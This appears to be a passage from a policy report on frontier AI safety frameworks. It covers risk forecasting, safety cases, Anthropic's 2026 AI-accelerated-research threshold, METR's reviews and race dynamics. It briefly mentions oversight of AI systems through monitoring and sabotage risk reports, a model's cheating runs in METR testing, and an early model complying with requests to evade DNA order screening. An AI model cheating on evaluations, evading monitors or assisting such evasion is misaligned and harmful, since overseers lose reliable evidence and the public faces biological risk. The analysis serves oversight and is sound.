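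Finally, a mature field would have a record of predictions that came true about as often as the forecasters expected. *Declare and Justify* notes that forecasts of dangerous capabilities have no such record, and that there may not be enough generations of models to build one before the models become dangerous. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who in 2023 compared predicting a new model's abilities to "a fun guessing game".

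Companies could start such a record with smaller questions. Before training a model, a company could publish how likely it thinks the model is to cross each early-warning level, or how likely outsiders are to find a serious jailbreak within a month of release. If it gave each of 50 such events a 10 percent chance and 20 happened, everyone would know to distrust its estimates. If about five happened, the company would have earned some trust on questions of that kind, though not necessarily on catastrophes.

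### How much confidence is reasonable

Some critics think that the companies' frameworks claim more knowledge than anyone has. Collman, Rogero and Brewer make this criticism most directly in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The paper appeared in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, but it gives the views of its three authors and not of MIRI as a whole. The paper reviews versions of the Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI frameworks dated from December 2023 to March 2025.

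Their main complaint is that none of the five frameworks provided for estimating how likely the company is to fail to anticipate, detect or guard against a danger. None stated how much risk would remain, or how much would be too much. NASA, by contrast, often publishes both its estimates of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. Oil companies investigate accidents and near misses partly to document dangers they didn't expect, whereas the frameworks concentrate on known dangers.

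To show how the wording hides this, Collman and colleagues insert the qualifications the companies left out. For example, where Google DeepMind describes safeguards for models that pose severe risks, they add that these are the models the company *assesses* to pose such risks, which excludes any dangerous model that the tests miss. They also think Anthropic contradicted itself when it left persuasion out of its commitments because it didn't understand the subject well enough, while promising to make a compelling case that it had overlooked no threat of substantial risk.

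Later changes have answered some of this criticism. OpenAI's April 2025 version explicitly treats test results as a lower bound on ability, and Anthropic now publishes risk reports. The criticism about numbers still applies. The usual defence is that any figure would be a guess that looks more precise than it is. Collman and colleagues reply that a risk assessment should show poor understanding as a wide range, and that critics can dispute an estimate only if someone publishes it. They are right, although a wide range may not help with the decision. They also expect an honest estimate to show that further scaling is reckless, but that expectation depends on their belief that superintelligent AI would most likely end in disaster.

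In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart, also at MIRI, propose requiring companies to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests as a condition of development. Outside experts would review each defence, and regulators would stop development if the tests revealed an unacceptable danger or the developer could not justify its assumptions. The table summarises how Barnett and Thiergart rate the assumptions about a model that already exists.

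| Assumption | If people misuse the model | If the model acts on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Perhaps justifiable, but difficult for attackers with a state's resources | Much harder, because a model may notice routes that people miss |
| A model that fails the proxy test would also fail the real task | Perhaps justifiable, with enough knowledge of the field | Unclear how anyone could justify it |
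| Evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability | Perhaps justifiable, if they have better access to the model than its users | Unclear how anyone could justify it |

A claim about future models also assumes that a milder ability will appear well before the dangerous one and that forecasts are accurate. Barnett and Thiergart don't think anyone can currently justify the first assumption rigorously, and a developer has no track record to support the second.

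Their proposal makes hidden judgments visible, which would improve almost any decision described in this section. Its strictness is more controversial. It requires all of the assumptions to hold with very high probability, so if several can't be justified today, it would stop the development of the most advanced models now, whatever the tests showed. People who think a catastrophe is likely will see this as the right result, but others will see it as a ban presented as a testing requirement. Regulators could require companies to declare and defend their assumptions without the automatic halt, but a company could then publish a weak defence and carry on.

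A more hopeful view is that the measurements will improve. OpenAI's reserve list, which holds dangers the company hopes to learn to measure, depends on this. Ziosi and colleagues give the view some support by pointing out that many of the field's open problems have become visible only because of earlier progress. They also distinguish problems that lack a scientific consensus from those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management and those where organisations fail to do what everyone already agrees on. Better experiments mainly help where the science is unsettled, and they can't make a company publish its risk tolerance.

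Measurement will probably mature faster in cybersecurity than in biology, because incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in give evaluators outcomes to study. Even in cybersecurity, a relationship found between test scores and real attacks may not hold for newer models.

Another option is to accept that judgment will remain and try to make it disciplined. No industry has a long series of its worst disasters to learn from. Nuclear regulators set limits without one, by combining failure records for pumps and valves with expert estimates of the rest. Collman and colleagues point out a limit to this comparison. Nuclear engineers understand how a reactor works and build in enough redundancy to survive several unexpected failures, while AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it.

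### Asking experts in a structured way

Structured expert elicitation is a set of methods for turning experts' opinions into estimates that others can check. It is unrelated to eliciting a model's best performance. The organisers divide a large question into smaller ones, such as how likely a novice is to complete each stage of making a weapon with and without a model. They recruit people from several fields, because a virologist, for example, may know little about AI. Each expert privately gives a best guess and a range. The organisers then circulate the answers and reasons without names, ask the experts to revise their estimates, and combine the results.

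Some organisers also ask test questions with known answers. An expert whose 90 percent ranges contain the true answer on only five out of ten questions is almost certainly overconfident, since someone with well-judged ranges would do that badly about once in 600 attempts. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives experts who do better on the test questions more weight in the final estimate.

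The verdict can depend on how a company combines the experts' estimates. If three experts put the chance of a successful attack at 0.1, 1 and 10 percent, the ordinary average is 3.7 percent. The geometric mean, which averages the estimates on a logarithmic scale, is 1 percent. A company with a limit of 2 percent would stop if it used the ordinary average and go ahead if it used the geometric mean, so it should choose the method before it sees the estimates.

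The methods don't create knowledge that the experts lack. Good answers about last year's laboratory work are weak evidence that someone can predict what a new kind of model will do. Experts who read the same papers may make the same mistake, and then their agreement looks like evidence when it isn't. The choice of experts also matters, particularly if it is made by the company that wants to release the model.

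### Arguing that a system is safe

In a safety case, a company has to show how its evidence supports its conclusion. It states a claim, such as "no user will cause severe harm with this model's cyber abilities", and divides it into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists several claims that could support such an argument: users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks, monitors catch people who do get it before they can do much damage, or only trustworthy people have access. Testers can derive a test from each claim. For the last one, they could try to open accounts under false identities and count how many they get.

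This format shows where an argument depends on a weak claim, and it places the burden of proof on the developer. It can also make several layers of protection look stronger than they are. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their failures are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them. If all three miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. Testers who examine each safeguard separately can't tell these situations apart.

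People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards, partly because the people responsible assumed its long service record showed it was safe. An AI company could make the same assumption after several releases without a disaster.

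A reviewer whose job is to attack the argument can reduce this danger. Anthropic (2025) tried this in a pilot report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 would cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR and an internal team that specialises in challenging the company's safety arguments both reviewed the report, and Anthropic published their reviews with it, with some text redacted. The company had already determined that the model was below the threshold for requiring such a report, so no decision depended on the outcome. Anthropic finalised the report in late October 2025, about five months after releasing the model. If the release had depended on the argument, Anthropic would have had to finish it much faster or delay the release.

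## One threshold followed through: AI-accelerated research at Anthropic

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amendment to its share-sale prospectus that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research. A day earlier, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 with a system card stating that this model had not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the two documents and finds that both can be true, because the system card covers only Mythos 5.2, while the prospectus determination also rests on progress the company expects.

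Unlike weapons or cyberattacks, automated research is not tied to one kind of harm. Anterola and colleagues expect it to make other dangers worse, because defenders would have less time to adapt to each new model and people might understand the models less well. They don't think anyone can yet estimate the expected harm, since nothing like it has happened. The three largest companies have therefore set thresholds for the speed of progress, which someone can at least try to measure.

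### The two routes

Anthropic's policy provides two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second applies if Anthropic sees, or expects to see, AI capabilities improving at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff or computing power can also speed up progress, but the policy is aimed at a feedback loop in which better models do more of the research that produces better models.

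A model that could do every researcher's job would be hard to overlook, but a company can reach the threshold gradually by the second route, through a series of models that only assist its staff.

The wording of the second route changed during 2026. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic pointed to the years 2018 to 2024 as the baseline up to version 3.0 of the policy, from February. By version 3.2, in April, the baseline was the pace the company would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions". According to Zinner, the policy in force in November also compares the current pace with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has observed without such contributions. In his paraphrase, it must seem likely that the trend would speed up progress further if it continued, whereas the April wording required only that it could.

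The newer baseline is closer to what the company wants to know, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anyone with a list of benchmark scores could estimate the pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic's research would progress in 2026 without AI, so outsiders need to know how the company estimated that pace.

### Doubling progress and doubling productivity

Anthropic defines a doubling as two years of baseline progress made in one year. In the policy's example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient at using it, so the "effective" scale of training grows ninefold. A company that doubles this pace has to achieve an 81-fold increase (9 × 9) in one year.

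If computing power still grows only threefold in that year, the algorithms must become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years. In this example, doubling overall progress without faster growth in computing power means tripling the pace of algorithmic progress.

According to the policy, doubling researchers' productivity is different, because doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. One possible reason is that researchers have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five to write the code and five to run the experiments. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the project takes about 5.4 weeks, which is about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace.

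Anthropic's employees reported a gain of this size in informal Slack polls. Those using the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and individual gains do not necessarily speed up the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

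### A common test in three steps

OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement requires a faster pace than Anthropic's over a shorter period. A model has to produce a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keep this up for several months. Google DeepMind's threshold requires that a model's use has led to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", but doesn't define "substantially". Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum that they think fits all three companies' wording, which is that a model causes progress at least five times as fast as the trend for at least three months.

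They argue that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds allow the same amount of extra progress. A company that runs at twice the baseline pace for a year gains 12 extra months of progress, as does one that runs at five times the baseline for three months, since 3 × (5 − 1) = 12. But the totals match only over those periods. A company that kept to twice the baseline for five years would gain five extra years of progress without meeting the common test.

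To apply the test, an auditor follows three steps:

1. Measure progress. Anterola and colleagues recommend the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. It remains useful as long as some of the benchmarks are still hard.
2. Fix a baseline. The auditor fits a trend line to the company's past scores over a set period, such as 2024. The period must not move. If the pace rose by 40 percent every year, each year would look only 1.4 times as fast as the last, although after three years the pace would be 2.7 times what it was at the start.
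3. Test for a break. The auditor takes the rise in score between an earlier leading model and the latest one, divides it by the time between them, and compares this rate with the baseline. The models must be at least three months apart, and the rate at least five times the baseline.

Anterola and colleagues apply the test to Claude Mythos Preview, using scores from Anthropic's own version of the index. They read the scores, somewhat imprecisely, from a system card. Their baseline is the 16-point rise from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet over 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. The first two rows of the table show their results, and the last row shows the same calculation with an earlier starting point.

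| Starting model | Rise to Mythos Preview | Days between them | Points per year | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 23 | 407 | 20.6 | 1.3 |

Their verdict depends on the comparison with Opus 4.5, because Opus 4.6 came out less than three months before Mythos Preview. The multiple is well short of five, so Mythos Preview did not cross the common threshold, though it would have crossed one that required only a doubling. But measured from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, progress was only 1.3 times as fast as the baseline. Scores rose only about 9 points a year between that model and Opus 4.5, so some of the later burst made up for a slow period. Anthropic defines a doubling in terms of a year's progress, and a four-month rise is weak evidence of that.

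The test also measures a model's effect on research only after a delay, because the model did not exist during the research that produced it. Any help it gives researchers shows up only in the scores of its successors. Anterola and colleagues accept this delay because they want a minimum that every company should be willing to adopt.

### February: a conclusion without enough support

Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It rated the risk of a catastrophe from these models automating research in any field as "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied substantially on evidence it had not published, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff used the model.

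METR did not think that the report adequately supported its conclusion. METR thought the survey had too few participants and answer options that were too coarse, and objected to how it framed the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers from surveys of this kind.

METR also objected to the argument itself, saying Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. An employee might truthfully answer that the model could not replace a researcher and still get much more done with its help.

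METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It had also run its own evaluations since Opus 4.6 was released, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. The conclusion was probably right, but the survey could have produced the same reassuring result for a more dangerous model.

### August: "less than a factor of 2"

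The second risk report came out on 14 August and covered February to July. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's best task-based tests had saturated, so the estimate of the pace of progress mattered more.

By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its main systems. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company believed AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its public report, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic estimated from its leading indicators that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". The company was fairly confident that the 2025 speed-up came from causes other than AI, but believed that its models had since done much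 to sustain the faster pace.

The public statement that the factor was below 2 was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it whether the effect was small or just short of the threshold. METR later read the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it treats as an early warning. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. KSL quotes METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

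The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. This figure would not be enough if Anthropic had to show that it was below the threshold, or if METR had to show that Anthropic was above it. Both groups could therefore accept the number and still disagree about what to do.

### November: METR's wider assessment

METR wrote the review as part of a longer investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October and included internal data and about 15 staff interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on the same day as the review. Its main published measure is Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

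thezvi quotes the assessment at length and compares it with earlier estimates in Anthropic's system cards. The table puts these beside the figures from the August report.

| Source | Estimated acceleration | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| August risk report, public version | Less than 2 times | Leading indicators |
| August risk report, private version | 1.97 times | METR's calculation from Anthropic's figures |
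| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5 times | Anthropic's estimate |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times | Anthropic's estimate, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | The index, including unreleased models |
| METR's overall judgement, November | About 2 times (perhaps 1.3 to 3) | All of METR's evidence, for well-specified tasks |

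METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess, Infobae reports, was that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but it considered that number very uncertain. Staff told METR that they still used models mostly as assistants, though there were signs that models would soon contribute more on their own. METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

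Five days before Anthropic's own announcement, Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already. Her reading is reasonable if a central estimate of about 2 is enough, but the interval also includes values well below a doubling of pace.

### What the estimate depends on

METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The scores that Anterola and colleagues collected show how much this could matter. Scores rose by 13.3 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, which roughly covers METR's baseline period, but by 16.4 points in the first year of that period. The ratio of any later pace to the baseline is therefore almost a quarter higher if the baseline is the whole period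 rather than its first year.

The policy's newer wording makes the baseline harder to choose. If the speed-up of 2025 had other causes, as Anthropic believes, it might count as the fastest extended progress without significant help from AI. Anthropic could then use that faster pace as its baseline, and AI would have to speed up research more to reach the threshold. The company would have to decide whether the fast period lasted long enough to count as "extended" and whether AI's contribution was small enough.

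The answer also depends on how much of the acceleration comes from AI. Suppose progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. If the causes simply add up, the other 20 percent would have raised the pace to 1.18 times the old rate without AI, so AI has made progress only 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. If AI accounts for the whole increase, the factor is 1.9. A company could therefore be very close to the threshold compared with its past pace, but well below it compared with what its pace would be today without AI. The policy uses the second comparison, which depends on AI's share of the increase, METR's least certain number.

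The index favours tasks whose results are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much better the models are at real work. The estimate also depends on which models the evaluator includes. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training between July and October, and METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card because it includes newer unreleased models. thezvi observes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the trend. An outsider who applied the three-step procedure to released models might therefore get a lower estimate than someone inside the company, and get it later.

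### Meeting a threshold by expecting to

Anthropic revised its account of the problem twice in about two weeks. In the first version of its prospectus, filed on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It distinguished this from what it had observed in current models, and removed a statement that it had not designated any of them as exceeding the threshold.

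Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) confirms the dates of the model's release and the final amendment. According to Zinner, the system card for Mythos 5.2 calls Anthropic's judgement that the model has not met the threshold "uncertain". The card also says the model does not seem close to replacing the research staff, so Anthropic met the threshold by the second route.

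The policy allows this because the second route applies when Anthropic "observe[s] or expect[s]" a doubling. Letting expectations count makes sense because the prospectus describes much of the evidence as "derived from lagging indicators". By the time those indicators show a faster trend, the company may already be using stronger models for its research. If Anthropic waited until METR's whole confidence interval was above 2, the true pace might be much higher by then.

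But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than an expectation. The prospectus contains no names or dates for the future models, and no figure for the acceleration Anthropic expects. Someone who expects AI to contribute more and more to research will probably expect a doubling eventually. Without a date, Anthropic can largely choose when that expectation is strong enough to count. It made the cautious choice in November, but the same wording would probably have let it make that determination months earlier, or wait for another model.

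Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the system card, Anthropic had promised more information soon about overall trends in acceleration.

### The missing evidence

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November determination depends on. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

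Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concerned METR. He described this as a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

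The argument about a roadmap is strongest for research methods, since a less careful developer could copy them. It is weaker for forecasts of a future model's scores, which reveal little about how to build the model, though they might encourage competitors to hurry. Anthropic could perhaps have published a range for the acceleration it expected without explaining the expected causes.

METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, Infobae reports. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them if there would have been no report without them. He also wants Congress to see the full version, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then examine the evidence while keeping it confidential from competitors.

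Even full disclosure might not have settled the question. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. But it would at least have let more readers find mistakes, as METR did when it noticed the miscounted survey answer in February.

### What Anthropic did next

On 5 November, McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its speed and where it stood under the policy. The report does not seem to have appeared by 4 December. In the prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

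Under the policy, Anthropic intends at that point to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. This "eyes on everything" plan addresses a danger mentioned in the prospectus, that the company may lose sight of processes that become too difficult for people to understand and control. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment, including examining their internal workings.

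Anthropic had already finished another planned measure, its internal method for finding jailbreaks, in October. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". As Zinner describes them, Anthropic's own plans for the threshold do not include a halt.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced further steps in an essay on 30 November. The company had postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improved its security and alignment work. It was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei attributed the delay to higher safety standards and denied that any incident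 had prompted it.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, published on techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay. Its prospectus of 26 October mentioned a recent decision to delay training a new model by more than a month. Anthropic made that decision before it determined that it had met the threshold, although it may have been expecting to. *Same Song, New Ticker* also objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can verify when training starts. If research moves at twice its old pace, stopping all of it for six weeks would lose about as much progress as three months of work at the old pace. But Anthropic postponed only one training run, and its other research could continue.

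Amodei also introduced a rule that addresses the feedback loop more directly. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a new frontier model, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop more capable ones. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and the company decides which work qualifies. Amodei calls the rule an experiment. Researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so they go without only the new model's improvements. The wait will therefore have little effect on the pace of progress unless the new model makes research much faster, and in that case 14 days may not be long enough for evaluators to find out what has changed.

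## How commercial pressure acts on the tests

A company and the public can read the same test result, agree on how dangerous a model is, and still want different decisions, because a mistake would harm one more than the other.

### Who pays for a mistake

Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a model's release costs its developer $1 billion and allows time to remove a danger. Without the delay, the danger might lead to a disaster costing $100 billion. The developer would bear $5 billion of that through lawsuits, lost customers and a lower share price, and other people would bear the rest.

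A delay is worthwhile when the chance of disaster is greater than the cost of the delay divided by the cost of the disaster. For society, that threshold is $1 billion ÷ $100 billion, or 1 percent. For the company, it is $1 billion ÷ $5 billion, or 20 percent. If everyone agrees that the chance is 10 percent, releasing the model immediately has an expected cost of $10 billion for society but only $500 million for the company, which saves $1 billion by not delaying. The company can therefore test honestly, report the result accurately and still release a model that society would want it to hold back.

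The real gap may be narrower. Customers also lose when a useful model comes late. If the delay would cost them $2 billion, society should wait only when the chance of disaster is above 3 percent. Many people at these companies also care about harm to strangers, whether or not the company would have to pay. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so its share of the damage shrinks as the disaster gets larger.

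The gap also affects how much testing is worth paying for. Suppose the company puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent, and a better test would change the estimate to either 0.5 or 15 percent. The company would release the model after either result, so the test has no commercial value to it. Society would want the model released after the low result and delayed after the high one. On the figures above, and ignoring the customers' losses, the test would be worth about $345 million to society.

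The law can make the company bear more of the cost, but existing penalties are small. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework, and what counts as a violation remains unclear, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Even if the company in the example were certain to pay such a fine for releasing the model, its limit would fall only from 20 percent to 19.98 percent. If it were liable for half the damage and could pay, the limit would fall to 2 percent.

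### The race between developers

A delay costs a developer more when a rival is ready to take its customers. Suppose two developers share a market worth $10 billion in profit, and each can test its next model strictly or quickly. If they make the same choice, they split the market evenly. If only one tests quickly, it gets to market first and takes $7 billion. But each quickly tested model costs each company an expected $1 billion, because an accident with either model would make the public distrust the whole industry. The table shows one company's expected profit.

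| | Rival tests strictly | Rival tests quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests strictly | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Company tests quickly | $6 billion | $3 billion |

The company earns $1 billion more by testing quickly, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both test quickly and earn $3 billion each. They would have earned $5 billion each if both had used strict tests, but neither can bring that about alone.

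Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a formal model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. Each team has some level of ability and chooses how much precaution to take, from 0 to 1. Precaution slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precaution wins. The winner's precaution is also the chance that its system causes no disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to a losing team, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

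If the teams know each other's abilities, the leading team ends up with this much precaution, to a maximum of 1:

Precaution = lead over the next team ÷ *e*

With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader takes 0.4 of full precaution, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If it took more, its rival would gain by taking less precaution and winning. For example, if the leader chose 0.6, the rival could win with a precaution just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the rival, but letting the leader win would be worth only 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3. If teams minded losing half as much, the leader could take 0.8 of full precaution, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20 percent.

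Armstrong and his co-authors found that adding more teams can increase the danger and, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities. The second finding counts against asking companies to publish detailed capability scores, though publication also lets outsiders see a danger coming.

The model assumes one race with one winner, but real companies release several AI systems a year and can lose customers after an accident, so its numbers don't describe the present industry. It does show why a company with a narrow lead may take fewer precautions than one with a wide lead, even if both fear a disaster equally.

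Precautions can narrow a developer's lead. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring adds 20 percent overhead. If computing power were the only limit on progress, OpenAI would need 12 months for work that an equally equipped rival without such monitoring could do in 10.

### Honest choices that favour a launch

In October 2024 Anthropic was testing an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some protections for its stricter safety tier were not ready, so finding that the model needed them would have delayed the release. In an article Mint carried that December, Logan Graham, who ran the testing team, said there might be "a psychological tension" between financial pressures and the company's safety promises, but never an actual one. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests models for developers, was less confident about the industry. He thought that without hard constraints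 it was "easy to do motivated reasoning" and cut the work a little short to keep up with competitors.

Both descriptions could be accurate. Testing involves many decisions that a sensible person could justify on technical grounds, and someone making one may not notice which way the launch schedule is influencing them.

| Decision | Choice that favours a launch | Honest reason for making it |
|---|---|---|
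| Wording the threshold | "Significant help" instead of a number | Nobody knows the right number |
| Choosing the proxy | A question set instead of a laboratory trial | The trial would take months |
| Elicitation | Stopping after a week of tuning | Scores have stopped rising |
| Timing | Giving outsiders the model shortly before launch | The final version wasn't ready earlier |
| Reading an unclear result | Blaming a worrying score on a flaw in the test | Tests often do have flaws |
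| Revising the threshold | Rewriting it as models approach it | The old wording was poor |

Small biases can add up. If each of these six choices lowers the company's estimate of the risk by a fifth, a true risk of 4 percent will look like about 1 percent. A reviewer who examined any one choice would find little to object to.

Unclear results are risky because people can choose an interpretation after seeing the scores. Suppose a dangerous model's results can be analysed in four defensible ways, each with an independent 30 percent chance of making the model look safe. The chance that at least one will do so is 76 percent. The choice of method can also change a result greatly. METR's three ways of counting GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating runs gave time horizons from 11 hours to more than 270 hours.

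Vague wording also has a legal advantage. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability. A law meant to make companies keep their promises has therefore given them a reason to promise less, and a lawyer who advises a company to write "as appropriate" may only be doing her job.

The same paper describes how xAI, the developer of the Grok models, revised its framework. An early draft contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on cyber evaluations, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. xAI had also promised to share its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The company may have had technical objections to the draft thresholds, but anyone relying on them lost the warning just after a model would have triggered it.

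### Days instead of weeks

Outside evaluators often get very little time with a model. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra for five business days before the model's release. It reduced the scope of its work and then got only four business days, or six calendar days, according to NPR. Several evaluation organisations, including SecureBio, use a voluntary standard called AEF-1, which advises that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

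Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects the problem to get worse. SecureBio had access to two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. According to The Decoder, reports were already circulating in April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

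Evaluators with a few days can put thousands of questions to a model, but they can't run a laboratory trial or recruit a large group of novices. They therefore tend to rely on the quickest proxies. They also have fewer chances to find a problem and try again. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest cyber range took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator with six calendar days could complete only three such runs in sequence. Running many copies at once would give more results, but the evaluator would have no more time to learn from the first results and improve the tools.

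Even a short test can be useful. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Its evaluators had asked the model to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With the separate biological filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1 percent of the requests, whereas earlier models tested this way had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full production safeguards had refused them throughout.

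SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model four days later. The evaluators had 15 weekdays between first access and the final report, many more than they had for the first Astra but fewer than 20. The updated version's perfect score shows that OpenAI fixed the fault on this set of requests, but it is weaker evidence about how the model handles requests that the evaluators had no time to write.

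One innocent explanation for late access is that the model is still changing. OpenAI changed the model's safeguards during SecureBio's assessment, so if the evaluators had started and finished a month earlier, they would have tested a version that customers never received. But a company can avoid this problem by setting the launch date after the tests, which would cost it some weeks of sales.

Evaluators have little power to insist on more time for testing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who refuses a four-day test may not get to test the model at all. Some evaluators also have financial or personal ties to the companies.

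### What the companies have put in writing

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from practice in high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 percent, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18.

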